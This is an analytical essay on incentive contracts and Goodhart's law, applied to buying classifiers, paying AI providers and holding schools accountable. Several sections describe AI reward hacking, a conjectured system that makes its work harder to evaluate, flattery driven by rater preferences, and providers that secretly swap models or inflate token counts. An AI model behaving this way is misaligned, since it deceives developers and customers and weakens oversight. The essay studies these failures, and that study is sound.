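The two sides then gain (*f*·*g*)²/(2|*g*|²) between them. In the first-best, the firm would choose *a* = *f*, for a gain of |*f*|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

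(*f*·*g*)²/(|*f*|²|*g*|²) = cos²*θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between *f* and *g* when drawn as arrows. If the hospital can set a fixed fee that leaves the firm just breaking even, it keeps this share of the first-best gain. The share is 1 if the score rewards every action in proportion to its value and 0 if the arrows are at right angles.

Suppose the firm can improve the classifier and can also tune it to quirks of the clinic that it guesses supplied the test cases. Both actions raise the score equally, but tuning does nothing for patients, so *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). The best slope is 1/2, and the firm does 0.5 units of each action. The hospital gets a value of 0.5 for work that costs 0.25, half of which is wasted on tuning, so the gain is 0.25, compared with 0.5 in the first-best. With a slope of 1, which would be right if only real improvement raised the score, the firm would do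 a full unit of each action, and the cost would equal the value, leaving no gain.

The loss grows as gaming becomes more effective. If a unit of gaming raises the score by *h* points, the best contract achieves 1/(1 + *h*²) of the first-best gain, which is 80% when *h* is 0.5 and 20% when *h* is 2. The average score under the best contract is 1 whatever *h* is, because the contract makes pay depend less on the score when gaming is more effective, and the two effects cancel. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the score how much of it is genuine.

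Leaving out a useful task can be as harmful as rewarding a useless one. If both actions are valuable but the test measures only the first, then *f* = (1, 1), *g* = (1, 0), and the hospital again loses half the gain. But the best slope here is 1, and strong pay does no harm, because in this version of the model doing more of one action doesn't make the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak pay depends on the two tasks competing for the agent's time.

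Budde shows that such interactions also change the measure of distortion. If work on one action makes the other easier, the share in the gaming example can rise from 1/2 to 3/4. For example, tuning the classifier to one clinic might produce software that speeds up the real work. If each action instead makes the other harder to the same degree, Budde's formula gives a share of 1/4. The angle between *f* and *g* is therefore a reliable guide to distortion only when the actions don't affect each other and are equally hard. In general, distortion depends on how close the firm's resulting work comes to the work the hospital would have chosen.

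Limited liability leaves the hospital worse off, because the fixed fee that makes the firm just break even is a payment from the firm to the hospital, and limited liability rules that out. The hospital then does best to halve the slope to 1/4, and it keeps 0.125. Gaming still halves what the hospital keeps, which would be 0.25 under limited liability if the score could not be gamed.

### What a longer test does to gaming

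With a noisy score and a firm that dislikes risk, the best slope becomes

*k* = *f*·*g*/(|*g*|² + *rσ*²).

The earlier formula for linear pay is the special case in which there is only one action and the score measures it without distortion. In the gaming example, the slope is 1/(2 + *rσ*²). The table assumes that *rσ*² is 2 with 100 test cases and is inversely proportional to the number of cases the hospital uses.

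| Test cases | *rσ*² | Real effort | Gaming | Share of first-best gain | Share if gaming were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 11% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 33% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |

With 25 cases, pay per point is so low that the hospital loses almost nothing to gaming. A larger test lets the hospital pay more per point, and the firm then does more of everything that raises the score. Going from 100 cases to an unlimited number doubles both real effort and gaming, from 0.25 to 0.5. The hospital still benefits, but the gap between the score and the classifier's value also doubles, and half of the gain is lost however many cases the test has.

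A hospital that doesn't expect gaming can end up worse off with a longer test. It would set the slope at 1/(1 + *rσ*²), as if the firm would not game the score. The two sides would then achieve 25% of the first-best gain with 200 cases, 22% with 400 and about 2% with 10,000. The hospital would get less than this, because a fixed fee set without gaming in mind would let the firm keep a profit from gaming.

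In this model, the firm starts gaming as soon as the slope rises above zero. Real gaming often needs an investment first, such as finding out where the test cases came from. If this costs 0.08, gaming is worthwhile only when the slope *k* exceeds 0.4, because it earns the firm *k*²/2 before that cost. With 100 cases, the best slope for an honest score is 0.33, so the firm doesn't game. With 400 cases, it would be 0.67, and the firm would game. The hospital should instead set the slope at 0.4, where it achieves 56% of the first-best gain. A scheme that has worked well for years could start to fail when the hospital gets a better test and raises the slope in response.

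Evidence from real jobs doesn't clearly support the idea that less noise leads employers to tie pay more closely to measured performance. Prendergast (2000), in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, argues that pay for output is more common in uncertain settings. In a predictable job, an employer knows what the worker should do and can monitor it. In an unpredictable one, the employer has to leave decisions to the worker, and pays for results so that the worker makes those decisions in the employer's interest. But this argument compares different jobs, whereas a hospital that lengthens its test reduces the noise without changing the firm's work, so the formula may still describe the hospital's choice correctly.

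### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several processes, and a contract model describes only some of them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart is the disappointment that follows from selecting on an imperfect measure. The highest score among twenty classifiers, for example, is probably partly luck. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards typical values, removes the predictable disappointment. It often doesn't improve the choice, because the classifier with the highest score may still be the best guess. A longer test helps only if the luck came from which test cases were drawn, and not if the chosen classifier happens to suit the kind of question on the test.

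In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores stops holding at very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Similarly, accuracy might correlate with good patient care among classifiers that score between 70% and 90%, but a classifier might be able to score above 95% only by learning the habits of the doctors who labelled the test.

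Causal Goodhart occurs when the principal acts on a correlation that isn't causal. Suppose the hospital notices that firms with tidy documentation deliver better classifiers, and writes its own supplier's documentation. The classifier will not improve if the correlation exists only because careful firms do both well.

The fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, involves another party with its own aims. An adversary may exploit a measure even if the principal pays it nothing. The cobra effect, as Manheim and Garrabrant call it, is the form closest to a contract, because the incentive itself gives the agent a reason to raise the measure in a way the principal did not intend. The name comes from a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

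Baker's model describes the cobra effect well and shows how much gaming to expect and how far to weaken the pay in response. A second kind of Goodhart failure arises in contracts with repeated testing, where the firm selects and submits its luckiest classifier. But Baker's linear model cannot represent extremal Goodhart, because a point of score is worth the same at every level. It also leaves out adversaries who don't respond to the pay, and the principal's own causal mistakes, since the principal only pays. The hospital also has to know *f* and *g* to set the slope, but many Goodhart failures happen because nobody had thought of the action that caused them.

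Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds tend to appear in this order as optimisation becomes stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, the hospital can learn little from a pilot with small payments about what would happen with large ones. The same is true in the example with a setup cost for gaming.

### Firms that respond to a prediction

Gaming can also undermine a statistical formula that nobody intended as an incentive. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a prediction model that is built from unmanipulated past data and then applied to people who know the formula and can alter their inputs at a cost.

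Suppose the hospital predicts each firm's quality from its published benchmark scores, giving score *i* a weight of *b*ᵢ, and hires the firm with the best prediction. If raising a score artificially by *d* costs a firm *cd*²/2, and a point of predicted quality is worth 1 to it, the firm will raise score *i* by *b*ᵢ/*c*. The prediction will then be too high by

Σ *b*ᵢ²/*c*.

Because the weights are squared, the hospital can reduce the error by spreading weight across several benchmarks. When *c* is 1, a single benchmark with a weight of 1 inflates the prediction by 1, while two with weights of 0.5 inflate it by 0.5. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, penalises the same sum of squared weights. Statisticians normally use it to stop a formula from fitting the noise in a small sample, and they need it less as the sample grows, but a larger sample is no reason to reduce the penalty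 for gaming.

If manipulation is nearly free up to some limit and then becomes extremely expensive, every firm manipulates up to the limit. The inflation is then proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is the penalty used in the lasso, another standard method. Neither penalty is right when the cost depends on the percentage change in a score. Hennessy and Goodhart therefore propose a more general procedure. The hospital works out how firms would manipulate their scores under each candidate set of weights, and picks the weights that predict best after that manipulation.

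The procedure requires the hospital to know how much manipulation costs the firms. If all firms have the same costs, the problem is mild, because they all inflate their predictions equally and the hospital still hires the right one. Unequal costs are more harmful, because the hospital can end up hiring a firm that is good at gaming over one that is good at building classifiers.

### When hard selection does harm

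El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that even when a score is closely related to quality, whether it is safe to select on depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. They treat the score as true quality plus an independent error and study how average quality changes as one keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction.

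| True quality | Error | As selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential | Quality stops rising |
| Limited range | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Quality keeps rising and the score remains a good guide |

Extreme values are much more common under a power law than under a normal curve. If quality has a limited range and the error follows a power law, an extremely high score almost certainly comes from an extremely large error, so the classifiers with the very best scores are no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law and describe it as harmful, though in this example the strictest selection is worse than milder selection but no worse than choosing at random.

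They also offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for normally distributed errors.

The results are worse when the size of the errors depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the score is right on average at every level of quality, but the errors have the thickest tails for the worst options. Stricter selection then lowers average quality without limit. In a less extreme simulation, they drew 100,000 versions of a content-recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, but the highest-scoring version gave a satisfaction of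 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of quality. When both are normally distributed and quality varies more than the error, average quality still rises with the score, which they call the benign case. But they construct an example in which large errors occur with low quality and a thinner tail makes quality fall faster, so a thin tail does not guarantee safety.

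The noise in a test score is unlikely to cause these failures, because it comes from counting correct answers and so has thin tails. The danger comes from rare classifiers that score far above their real performance. Suppose one of a firm's 1,000 candidates has memorised leaked test cases, so it scores 30 points above its true accuracy and comes first. If the firm picks at random from the top 100 instead of taking the top scorer, it chooses this candidate only 1% of the time, and the average overestimate falls from 30 points to 0.3. Demski and Garrabrant describe this method, known as quantilization, and show that if the average error across all candidates is at most *c*, choosing at random from the top fraction *f* overestimates by at most *c*/*f* on average. However, someone has to know *c* to use this bound, and a firm paid by its score would rather submit the top scorer.

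### Whether reward hacking is unavoidable

In machine learning, reward hacking means raising a measured reward without doing what the designers wanted. Wang and Huang (2026) claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any optimised AI agent will do this, whatever the training method. They adapt the multitask model, with the developer as the principal and the AI system as the agent.

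The main theorem starts from four assumptions: quality has many dimensions, the evaluation covers fewer of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and it has limited resources. A further number, *λ*, says how far the system follows the evaluation instead of the developer's true aims. If the developer gives dimension *i* a weight of *w*ᵢ and the evaluation gives it *r*ᵢ, the system behaves as if the weight were

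*λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ

for a measured dimension and (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ for an unmeasured one. As long as *λ* is above zero, the unmeasured dimensions lose weight relative to the others. The system therefore puts too little effort into them, and the developer gets less than the best possible result.

The conclusion follows from these weights, but it doesn't set a minimum size for the loss. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is measured, *w* and *r* both equal 1 where they apply, and quality rises with the square root of effort. If *λ* is 0.9, the system spends about 99% of its effort on the measured dimension and the developer loses 23% of the achievable value. If *λ* is 0.1, the system spends 55% there and the loss is about 0.1%. Reward hacking is unavoidable in both cases, but only in the first is the loss large enough to be a concern.

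A critic can also object that a single score can count every dimension of quality. Wang and Huang assume that if an evaluation produces fewer numbers than there are dimensions, it must give some dimensions no weight. But a single score that counted every dimension at its true value would cause no distortion. In Baker's terms, the loss depends on the angle between the score and the value, so one number is enough if it points in the right direction. Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction among many, but with the linear objective in their model, the developer cares about only one direction. Finding a score that points the right way is a serious practical difficulty, but the theorem doesn't show that it is insurmountable.

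The assumption that the system responds to evaluation is more plausible when the evaluation is used to train the system than when the system is only promised rewards. Su (2026, *Incentive-Responsive Agents*) ran two language models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. In Su's simulation, verifying results and adjusting resources accordingly cut the rate of gaming from 0.333 to 0.115, but Su designed the simulated agents to respond to incentives.

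Wang and Huang also propose an index that would show, before release, where a system is likely to cheat. The index is the system's weight on each dimension divided by the developer's. For example, if human raters prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, the index is high for user satisfaction, which predicts flattery. Wang and Huang suggest that a value above 1 always means too much effort, but this is wrong when resources are limited. Suppose three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 5, 1.1 and 0.5. With the same square-root returns, the second gets about 5% of the effort, far below the one-third that would be best for the developer. The index can still help to compare dimensions if the developer can estimate the true weights. Wang and Huang leave testing it to later work.

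Their second theorem concerns systems that use many tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of dimensions on which the system can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose a tenth of the pairs interact and the developer can check five dimensions per tool. The checks then cover at most 500 of 595 dimensions with 100 tools, and at most 5,000 of about 51,000 with 1,000 tools. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share shrinks as tools are added. They also conclude that reward hacking gets steadily worse, but they do not prove this. Most interactions may matter little, and a test of the finished task can catch many of them at once.

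Finally, Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start spending effort to make its work harder to evaluate, so greater capability could leave the developer worse off. They offer only a partial argument for this. A contract with a fixed *g* cannot describe this behavior, because the agent would be changing *g* itself. The equivalent for a hospital would be a firm that delivered a classifier too complicated for anyone to check, and neither a longer test nor a better slope would solve that.

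## Calculations from recorded learning curves and benchmark results

Four papers co-written by the computer scientist Eden Saig use published test results to calculate what these contracts would cost a buyer with real models. For each model, or each training-set size, they use how often each score was recorded as the probability of that score, and they assign each option a cost. They then compute the contract with the lowest maximum payment, or the lowest average payment, that makes the option the buyer wants the most profitable for the party being paid.

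The calculations show how large the payments would have to be, but not how a real provider would behave, because nobody signed these contracts or received any money. Most of the models, such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, and the dollar figures are best read as illustrations.

### Learning curves for handwritten digits

In *Delegated Classification*, Saig and colleagues computed contracts from a database that records the accuracy of standard learning methods trained on 16 to 32,768 examples. They focused on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and assumed that each example costs the firm one unit. The database contains between 5 and 125 repetitions of each training run, so their calculations include random variation in training as well as in the choice of test cases.

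The required budget falls as the test gets longer. Saig and colleagues fitted a neural network's accuracy with *n* examples as about 1 − 1.89/*n*^0.33, which gives about 85% for 2,048 examples. If luck in training is ignored, a threshold contract for 2,048 examples needs a budget of roughly 6,100 with 25 test cases, 3,100 with 100 and 2,100 with 1,000. When they included the luck recorded in training, they found that the budget stays above the cost of the work even for reasonably long tests.

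Two methods that cost the same to train can need very different budgets when the work is delegated. The neural network and a method that combines many decision trees reach the same accuracy at two points, about 74% with 362 examples and about 94% with 23,170. A hospital that trained its own classifier would pay the same for either method at each point. If it delegates the work, it needs a budget about 100 units lower for the trees than for the network at the first point, but about 100,000 units higher at the second, a difference of more than four times the cost of the examples.

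This is because the budget depends on how fast accuracy is still rising. The trees are more accurate between the two crossings, so their curve is steeper at the first and flatter at the second. Where the curve is flat, a firm that skimps on data loses so little accuracy that the test can hardly detect the loss.

Threshold contracts were often optimal even where the theory doesn't guarantee it. Across eight learning methods, a threshold was optimal for 92.6% of the training-set sizes that a contract could induce, though the paper's main text gives the figure only as "more than 85%". Using only threshold contracts raised the budget by about 0.3% on average. The perceptron had the monotone likelihood ratio property in only 69% of cases, but a threshold was optimal in 94%. These calculations used 10-case tests on a single dataset, so they are weak evidence about longer tests.

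A real buyer would also have to estimate the learning curve. Saig and colleagues gave the principal a small pilot set of *k* examples, which it used to train small classifiers and extrapolate from their results. The principal did best when it trained once at each of many training-set sizes, up to the largest the pilot set allowed, instead of repeating the smaller runs to average out their noise.

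The gain from delegation was measured as the number of examples the firm used divided by *k*. It began at about 10, rose to about 30 when *k* was around 190, and fell back to about 10 as *k* approached 1,000. On the fitted curve, a 30-fold increase from 190 examples would raise accuracy from about 67% to 89%. But this measure compares the firm's classifier with one trained on the pilot set alone. It does not account for other ways the hospital could have spent its budget, such as buying more labels itself.

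The worst results came from overestimating the curve, which led the firm to use the smallest training set available, with 16 examples. The fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 24% at that size. A buyer with an uncertain estimate should therefore set the target somewhat below that estimate.

### What payment per token rewards

Buyers of text from a language model usually pay a fixed price per token, so the provider earns the same amount from a token whichever model produced it. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig and colleagues estimated that generating a million tokens takes $0.64 of electricity with the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) and $0.18 with the smallest (7 billion). A provider that secretly replaced the largest model with the smallest would save 72% of that cost. The customer would see little difference in the bill, because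 the average lengths of the models' answers differed by less than 8%.

A provider could make the switch harder to notice by sending only one request in twenty to the small model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, a later paper by Saig and colleagues, cites Cai and colleagues, who concluded that such switches are hard to detect from the answers alone.

Payment per token also rewards a provider for overstating the number of tokens. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, and the customer doesn't see which one the model used. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model produces the answer "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens and the provider bills for seven. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that if a provider must disclose how its model generates text, finding the most profitable false count without arousing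 suspicion is hard. A fast algorithm still finds counts that overcharge customers significantly. The paper proposes charging per character instead, since the number of characters doesn't depend on how the provider divides the text.

A price per character still leaves the provider free to use a cheaper model or write longer answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly lengthen answers. All five increased the bill substantially and left the answers about as useful as before. The paper also proposes a check that customers can run themselves, by adding an instruction that would normally make the answer longer. If the provider has already inflated its answers, the instruction has much less effect.

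### Paying for quality when costs are unknown

A contract that pays for the quality of each answer removes the direct reward for extra tokens. It can also deter the provider from switching to a cheaper model, but only if the payment is large enough, and the customer seldom knows how much the provider would save by switching. Saig and colleagues' cost-robust contracts, introduced earlier, require only an upper limit *b* on that saving.

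Suppose the contract pays *B* whenever an answer passes some test of quality. Let *s* be the pass rate of the best model and *q* the highest pass rate of any cheaper model. By the budget formula for threshold contracts, the smallest payment that keeps the provider on the best model is *b*/(*s* − *q*). The average payment is then

*Bs* = *b*/(1 − *q*/*s*).

A customer with a tight budget should choose the test with the largest difference between the two pass rates. One who wants the lowest average payment should choose the test with the smallest ratio *q*/*s*. Saig and colleagues prove that these contracts are the best robust ones for the two aims if a contract may also pay part of the amount for some scores.

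When an answer can only pass or fail, there is only one payment to set, so the two aims lead to the same contract. Saig and colleagues computed this contract for two sets of programming problems, using three sizes of CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for writing code. MBPP has 974 beginners' problems, and HumanEval has 164 harder ones. The contract was more expensive for the easier problems because the smaller models scored closer to the largest one on them.

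The payment was 14.9% higher on MBPP and 14.7% higher on HumanEval when the customer did not know the provider's exact costs. Nearly all of this increase comes from the cost estimates. Replacing the largest model with the middle one saves the provider about 40 cents per million tokens, but a customer who knows only the range of costs must allow for the 46 cents that the smallest model would save.

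For conversation, Saig and colleagues used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The table lists, in dollars per million tokens, the best contracts in which pay never falls as the grade rises.

| Aim of the contract | What the customer knows about costs | Average payment | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average payment | Exact costs | 4.19 | 10.60 |
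| Lowest average payment | Only the range | 4.82 | 12.20 |
| Lowest budget | Exact costs | 4.73 | 6.16 |
| Lowest budget | Only the range | 5.48 | 6.63 |

The contract with the lowest average payment pays only for the best answers. The contract with the lowest budget pays nothing for the worst grade, a basic amount for middle grades and extra for the highest. It costs the customer about 13% more on average but roughly halves the largest payment, so it may suit a provider that dislikes risk.

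Knowing only the range of costs raises the average payment by 15% under the first aim. It raises the budget from $6.16 to $6.63, or 7.6%, under the second. The paper gives this second increase as 1.7%, which doesn't match its own figures and is probably a misprint.

The average payment under the four contracts is between 6.5 and 8.6 times the estimated cost of electricity for the largest model. The table's figures imply that, under the robust contract with the lowest average payment, this model earned the payment on about 39% of its answers and the smaller model that was hardest to deter earned it on about 36%. Even if all 160 answers per model were independent, the standard error of this difference of about three points would be about five points. The true difference could easily be twice as large, which would halve the payment, or it could be close to zero, and then the contract would not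 work.

Dropping the rule that a higher grade can't earn less than a lower one makes this weakness worse. The robust contract with the lowest average payment then costs $0.92 on average, an apparent saving of 81%, but pays up to $73.40. These figures imply that it pays for a single grade, which the largest model received on one answer in 80 and a smaller model received about half as often. The contract therefore depends on one or two answers in the benchmark and would probably fail on new questions.

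Paying for each answer according to its own grade also makes quality expensive. A customer who based one payment on the grades of many answers could tell the models apart more reliably and pay less per answer.

### Paying for a second evaluation

More reliable grading costs money, so the adaptive contracts described earlier call for a second evaluation only after certain first results. *Clause for Concern*, an early version of that work by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of computer code, where compiling is nearly free but review by a programmer is expensive.

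Saig and colleagues calculated an adaptive contract from AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 requests with answers from many models. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The first evaluation was free and checked only whether the answer had at least 250 characters. A person could then compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, at a cost of $0.30. An answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the customer.

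Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without further evaluation. A person evaluates every short answer, and the customer pays $0.47 if it wins. With GPT-4o, 11% of answers are short and 46% of those win, so the customer pays the provider about 5 cents per answer and spends another 3 cents on evaluation. The answers are worth $1.08 on average, which leaves the customer with $1.00 per answer.

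That is 14% better than the best contract that always or never uses the second evaluation. The figures imply that under this alternative the customer accepts GPT-4o Mini, paying almost nothing, and is left with about $0.88. Having a person judge every answer would cost more than the 20 cents of value that GPT-4o adds, but the adaptive contract gets the customer that value for about 8 cents.

The gain was largest when a winning answer was assumed to be worth about $3, and it remained positive when the assumed cost of evaluation was five times higher or lower. When Saig and colleagues redrew the sample of requests 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of the draws. In those draws, the gain was mostly between 1.5% and 21%.

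A more serious weakness is that the provider can control the length of its answers. A short answer from GPT-4o Mini wins 39% of the time, so the provider earns about 18 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for a long one. A provider that told GPT-4o Mini to keep every answer under 250 characters would make more profit than an honest provider using GPT-4o, as long as about one answer in ten still won. The customer would also have to pay for a human evaluation every time. The calculation leaves this out because it lets the provider choose only among three models with their recorded behavior.

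The second case uses SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix 500 reported bugs in real software. The customer wants GPT-5, which fixes 65% of the bugs and costs 140 in the benchmark's units. GPT-5 mini fixes 59.8% and costs 18. The customer first tries the model on two bugs, and can then pay to test it on eight more.

Saig and colleagues found that the best policy depends on how much the larger test costs. When the cost is low, the customer should run the test only if both initial attempts succeed. At a higher cost, the customer should run it only if both fail, and at a still higher cost, never. The paper's success rates and costs give the following figures for the three policies.

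| When to run the larger test | How often, with GPT-5 | Average payment | Largest payment | Best if the larger test costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two successes | 42% | 217 | 16,100 | Less than 540 |
| After two failures | 12% | 379 | 97,100 | 540 to 3,400 |
| Never | 0% | 797 | 1,900 | More than 3,400 |

The middle policy saves money because GPT-5 seldom fails both initial attempts, so the customer seldom pays for the larger test. It works by offering a very large prize for failing those two attempts and then succeeding on all eight others. A provider that failed the first two on purpose would raise its average payment from 379 to about 3,100. Few customers would offer such a contract, and it would be excluded by a rule that payment must never fall as the number of successes rises.

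When each attempt costs the customer 125 units to evaluate, the best design uses 3 initial attempts and 17 more in the larger test. When Saig and colleagues made the results of different attempts correlated, the optimal policies stayed simple, but the contract became more expensive. They also assumed that the customer always wants GPT-5, so the calculation gives the cheapest way to buy it but doesn't show whether five more successes per hundred attempts are worth nearly eight times the running cost.

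The customer could reduce the cost of evaluation by checking only a random sample of answers. In the AlpacaEval contract, it could check one short answer in ten and pay $4.70 if that answer wins. The provider's average pay for any given model would stay the same, so its incentives wouldn't change, but evaluation would cost 90% less. Checking one in a hundred and paying $47 would reduce the cost further. As the sample shrinks, the cost of evaluation approaches zero and the promised payment grows without limit. The customer can always improve on a contract in this way, so there is no best contract and the economic model has no equilibrium.

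Saig and colleagues prove that either of two restrictions ensures that a best contract exists again. Under the first, the customer can't commit to checking a given share of answers. The provider will then believe that the customer checks at random only if the customer is equally well off checking or not checking, so the payment for an unchecked answer must equal the cost of a check plus the average payment after a check. Under the second, a check can lower the payment but never raise it, as when a closer look at some code reveals a fault.

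Random checks can still save money under these restrictions. In one of the paper's examples, the best contract without randomness costs the customer 6.6. Random checks reduce this to 6.315 under the first restriction and 6.375 under the second. With neither restriction, the customer could bring the cost arbitrarily close to 6.0, the cost if checks were free.

### Customers who can leave at any time

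A customer's freedom to leave can make a contract fail, for the reasons given in the section on threshold contracts. The benchmark data from Velasevic and colleagues show how much money is at stake.

In those data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61% of programming tasks at $27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds on 50% at $8.05. If the customer commits to a fixed number of tasks, a payment of about $173 per success is enough to make the provider use Opus, because the 11 extra successes per hundred tasks then cover its extra cost.

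If the customer instead leaves after the first success, no payment per success is large enough to make the provider choose Opus. Reaching one success costs an average of $44.31 with Opus and $16.10 with Sonnet, so the provider earns an average of $28.21 more with Sonnet, whatever the payment.

Whether payment per success fails depends on which two models are compared. With reasoning set to high, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on 72% of the same tasks at $9.28, and Sonnet 3.7 succeeds on 54% at $7.78. The newer model costs less per success, so a customer who leaves after one success does no harm. Payment per success is most likely to fail when a better model is much more expensive and only slightly more reliable.

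Paying only for an unbroken run of successes can fail to induce a provider to use the better model, even when the contract has a limited length. Velasevic and colleagues describe a contract of at most two tasks, with models that succeed 75% and 25% of the time. The better model costs the provider *c* per task, and the worse one costs nothing. The contract pays 2*c* for one success in one task and 4*c* for two in two, which is enough to induce the provider to use the better model if the length is fixed at either one or two tasks. But if the customer leaves after a success on the first task and stays for the second after a failure, the provider earns an average of 0.25*c* after costs with the better model and 0.5*c* with the worse one.

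Their solution, as described earlier, pays if the whole record is at least as likely under the better model. With Opus and Sonnet, *j* successes and *k* failures earn the payment when

(0.50/0.61)^*j* × (0.50/0.39)^*k* ≤ 1.

In other words, at least about 55.5% of the tasks must have succeeded. That means 14 successes after 25 tasks, or 28 after 50.

Basing payment on the whole record costs the customer much less than paying for each success. With the number of tasks fixed at 25, a budget of about $1,130 is enough, and the customer pays about $860 on average for work that costs $676. At $173 per success, the average payment would be about $2,630.

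A customer who can leave early needs a budget of at least $1,130, because the contract must also work if the customer stays for all 25 tasks. The number of possible leaving rules is enormous, but Velasevic and colleagues find the hardest one to contract for by working backwards from the last task. In their synthetic example, that rule is to leave when the record is close to the dividing line. The models are then hard to tell apart, so the payment gives the provider little reason to choose the better one.

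The contract can be harsh on an honest provider, who would go unpaid about 23% of the time after 25 tasks despite using Opus. A customer who leaves after one failure and one success pays nothing, even though the service completed a task. Velasevic and colleagues can limit such cases by having the customer pay unless the record is more than 1/*α* times as likely under Sonnet as under Opus. An honest provider then goes unpaid with probability at most *α*, no matter when the customer leaves. But a smaller *α* requires a larger budget, because a provider using Sonnet also gets paid more often. The contract guarantees that the provider prefers Opus to Sonnet, but not that the provider profits from every kind of customer.

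To judge a record this way, the customer must know both models' success rates. Velasevic and colleagues also give a version for a customer who knows only the success rate the provider promised. The customer starts with the number 1, lowers it after each success, raises it after each failure, and pays if it is low enough at the end. The customer chooses the size of the steps. With a promised rate of 61% and the right step size, this rule is identical to the one above, and nearby step sizes cost only slightly more. But setting the payment still requires estimates of the cheaper model's success rate and of both models' costs.

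A contract designed against one cheaper model may fail to deter another. In a synthetic example, a contract deterred the alternative it was designed against but not some that were both less accurate and more expensive. In the real data, however, a 25-task contract that induced Sonnet 4.5 over Sonnet 3.7 also deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard.

All these calculations treat the recorded success rates as exact. The rates for Opus and Sonnet come from only 50 tasks, so the 11-point gap between them has a standard error of about 10 points. If the true rates were 58% and 52%, the customer would have overestimated the gap, like the principal who overestimated the learning curve. The 25-task contract with a budget of $1,130 would then not cover the extra cost of Opus, and the provider would use Sonnet.

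## Field evidence from people paid by test scores

People in schools have been paid or punished according to noisy test scores for decades, whereas the calculations on benchmark data involved no actual payments. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, report that by spring 2002 nearly every American state held schools accountable for test results. California spent almost $700 million on rewards in 2001, including bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers in the schools that improved most. Some states could also close a failing school or replace its staff.

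Teaching, like labelling records, is hard to monitor. A school's score is an average over the pupils who sat the test, so a small school is in effect a small test set.

### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

The median American elementary school has 69 pupils in each grade. For a school of that size, Kane and Staiger put the 95% confidence interval for the average score at roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools. The interval is so wide because differences between schools account for only 10% to 15% of the variation in pupils' scores.

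Many states rewarded the change in a school's score from one year to the next, which is even noisier. Kane and Staiger estimated how much of this change is chance by checking whether it reverses. An unusually able group of pupils raises the score in one year, and the score falls back when the next group arrives. Successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5 if scores were pure noise, and zero if every change were permanent. In fourth-grade mathematics in North Carolina the correlation was −0.37, so about three quarters (0.37/0.5) of the variation in yearly changes was temporary. The sample was large, since Kane and Staiger had obtained scores for nearly 300,000 of the state's pupils for a companion paper.

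The table gives the share of the variation between schools that did not last.

| Measure of a school | Smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain by the same pupils since last year | 56% | 34% |
| Change in the average score since last year | More than 80% | More than 60% |

The largest schools had about four times as many pupils as the smallest, but most of the yearly change in their scores was still temporary. Some causes affect a whole class or school at once, such as a disruptive pupil or, in Kane and Staiger's example, a dog barking in the car park on the day of the test. Testing more pupils exposed to the same disturbance does not average out its effect, just as adding variants of one mathematics problem adds little information to a benchmark. The measure in the first row looks more reliable, but part of its persistence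 comes from lasting differences in the families each school serves.

North Carolina gave special recognition each year to the 25 schools with the largest gains. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. The small schools won more often because their gains had over four times the variance, though they were no better on average. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%.

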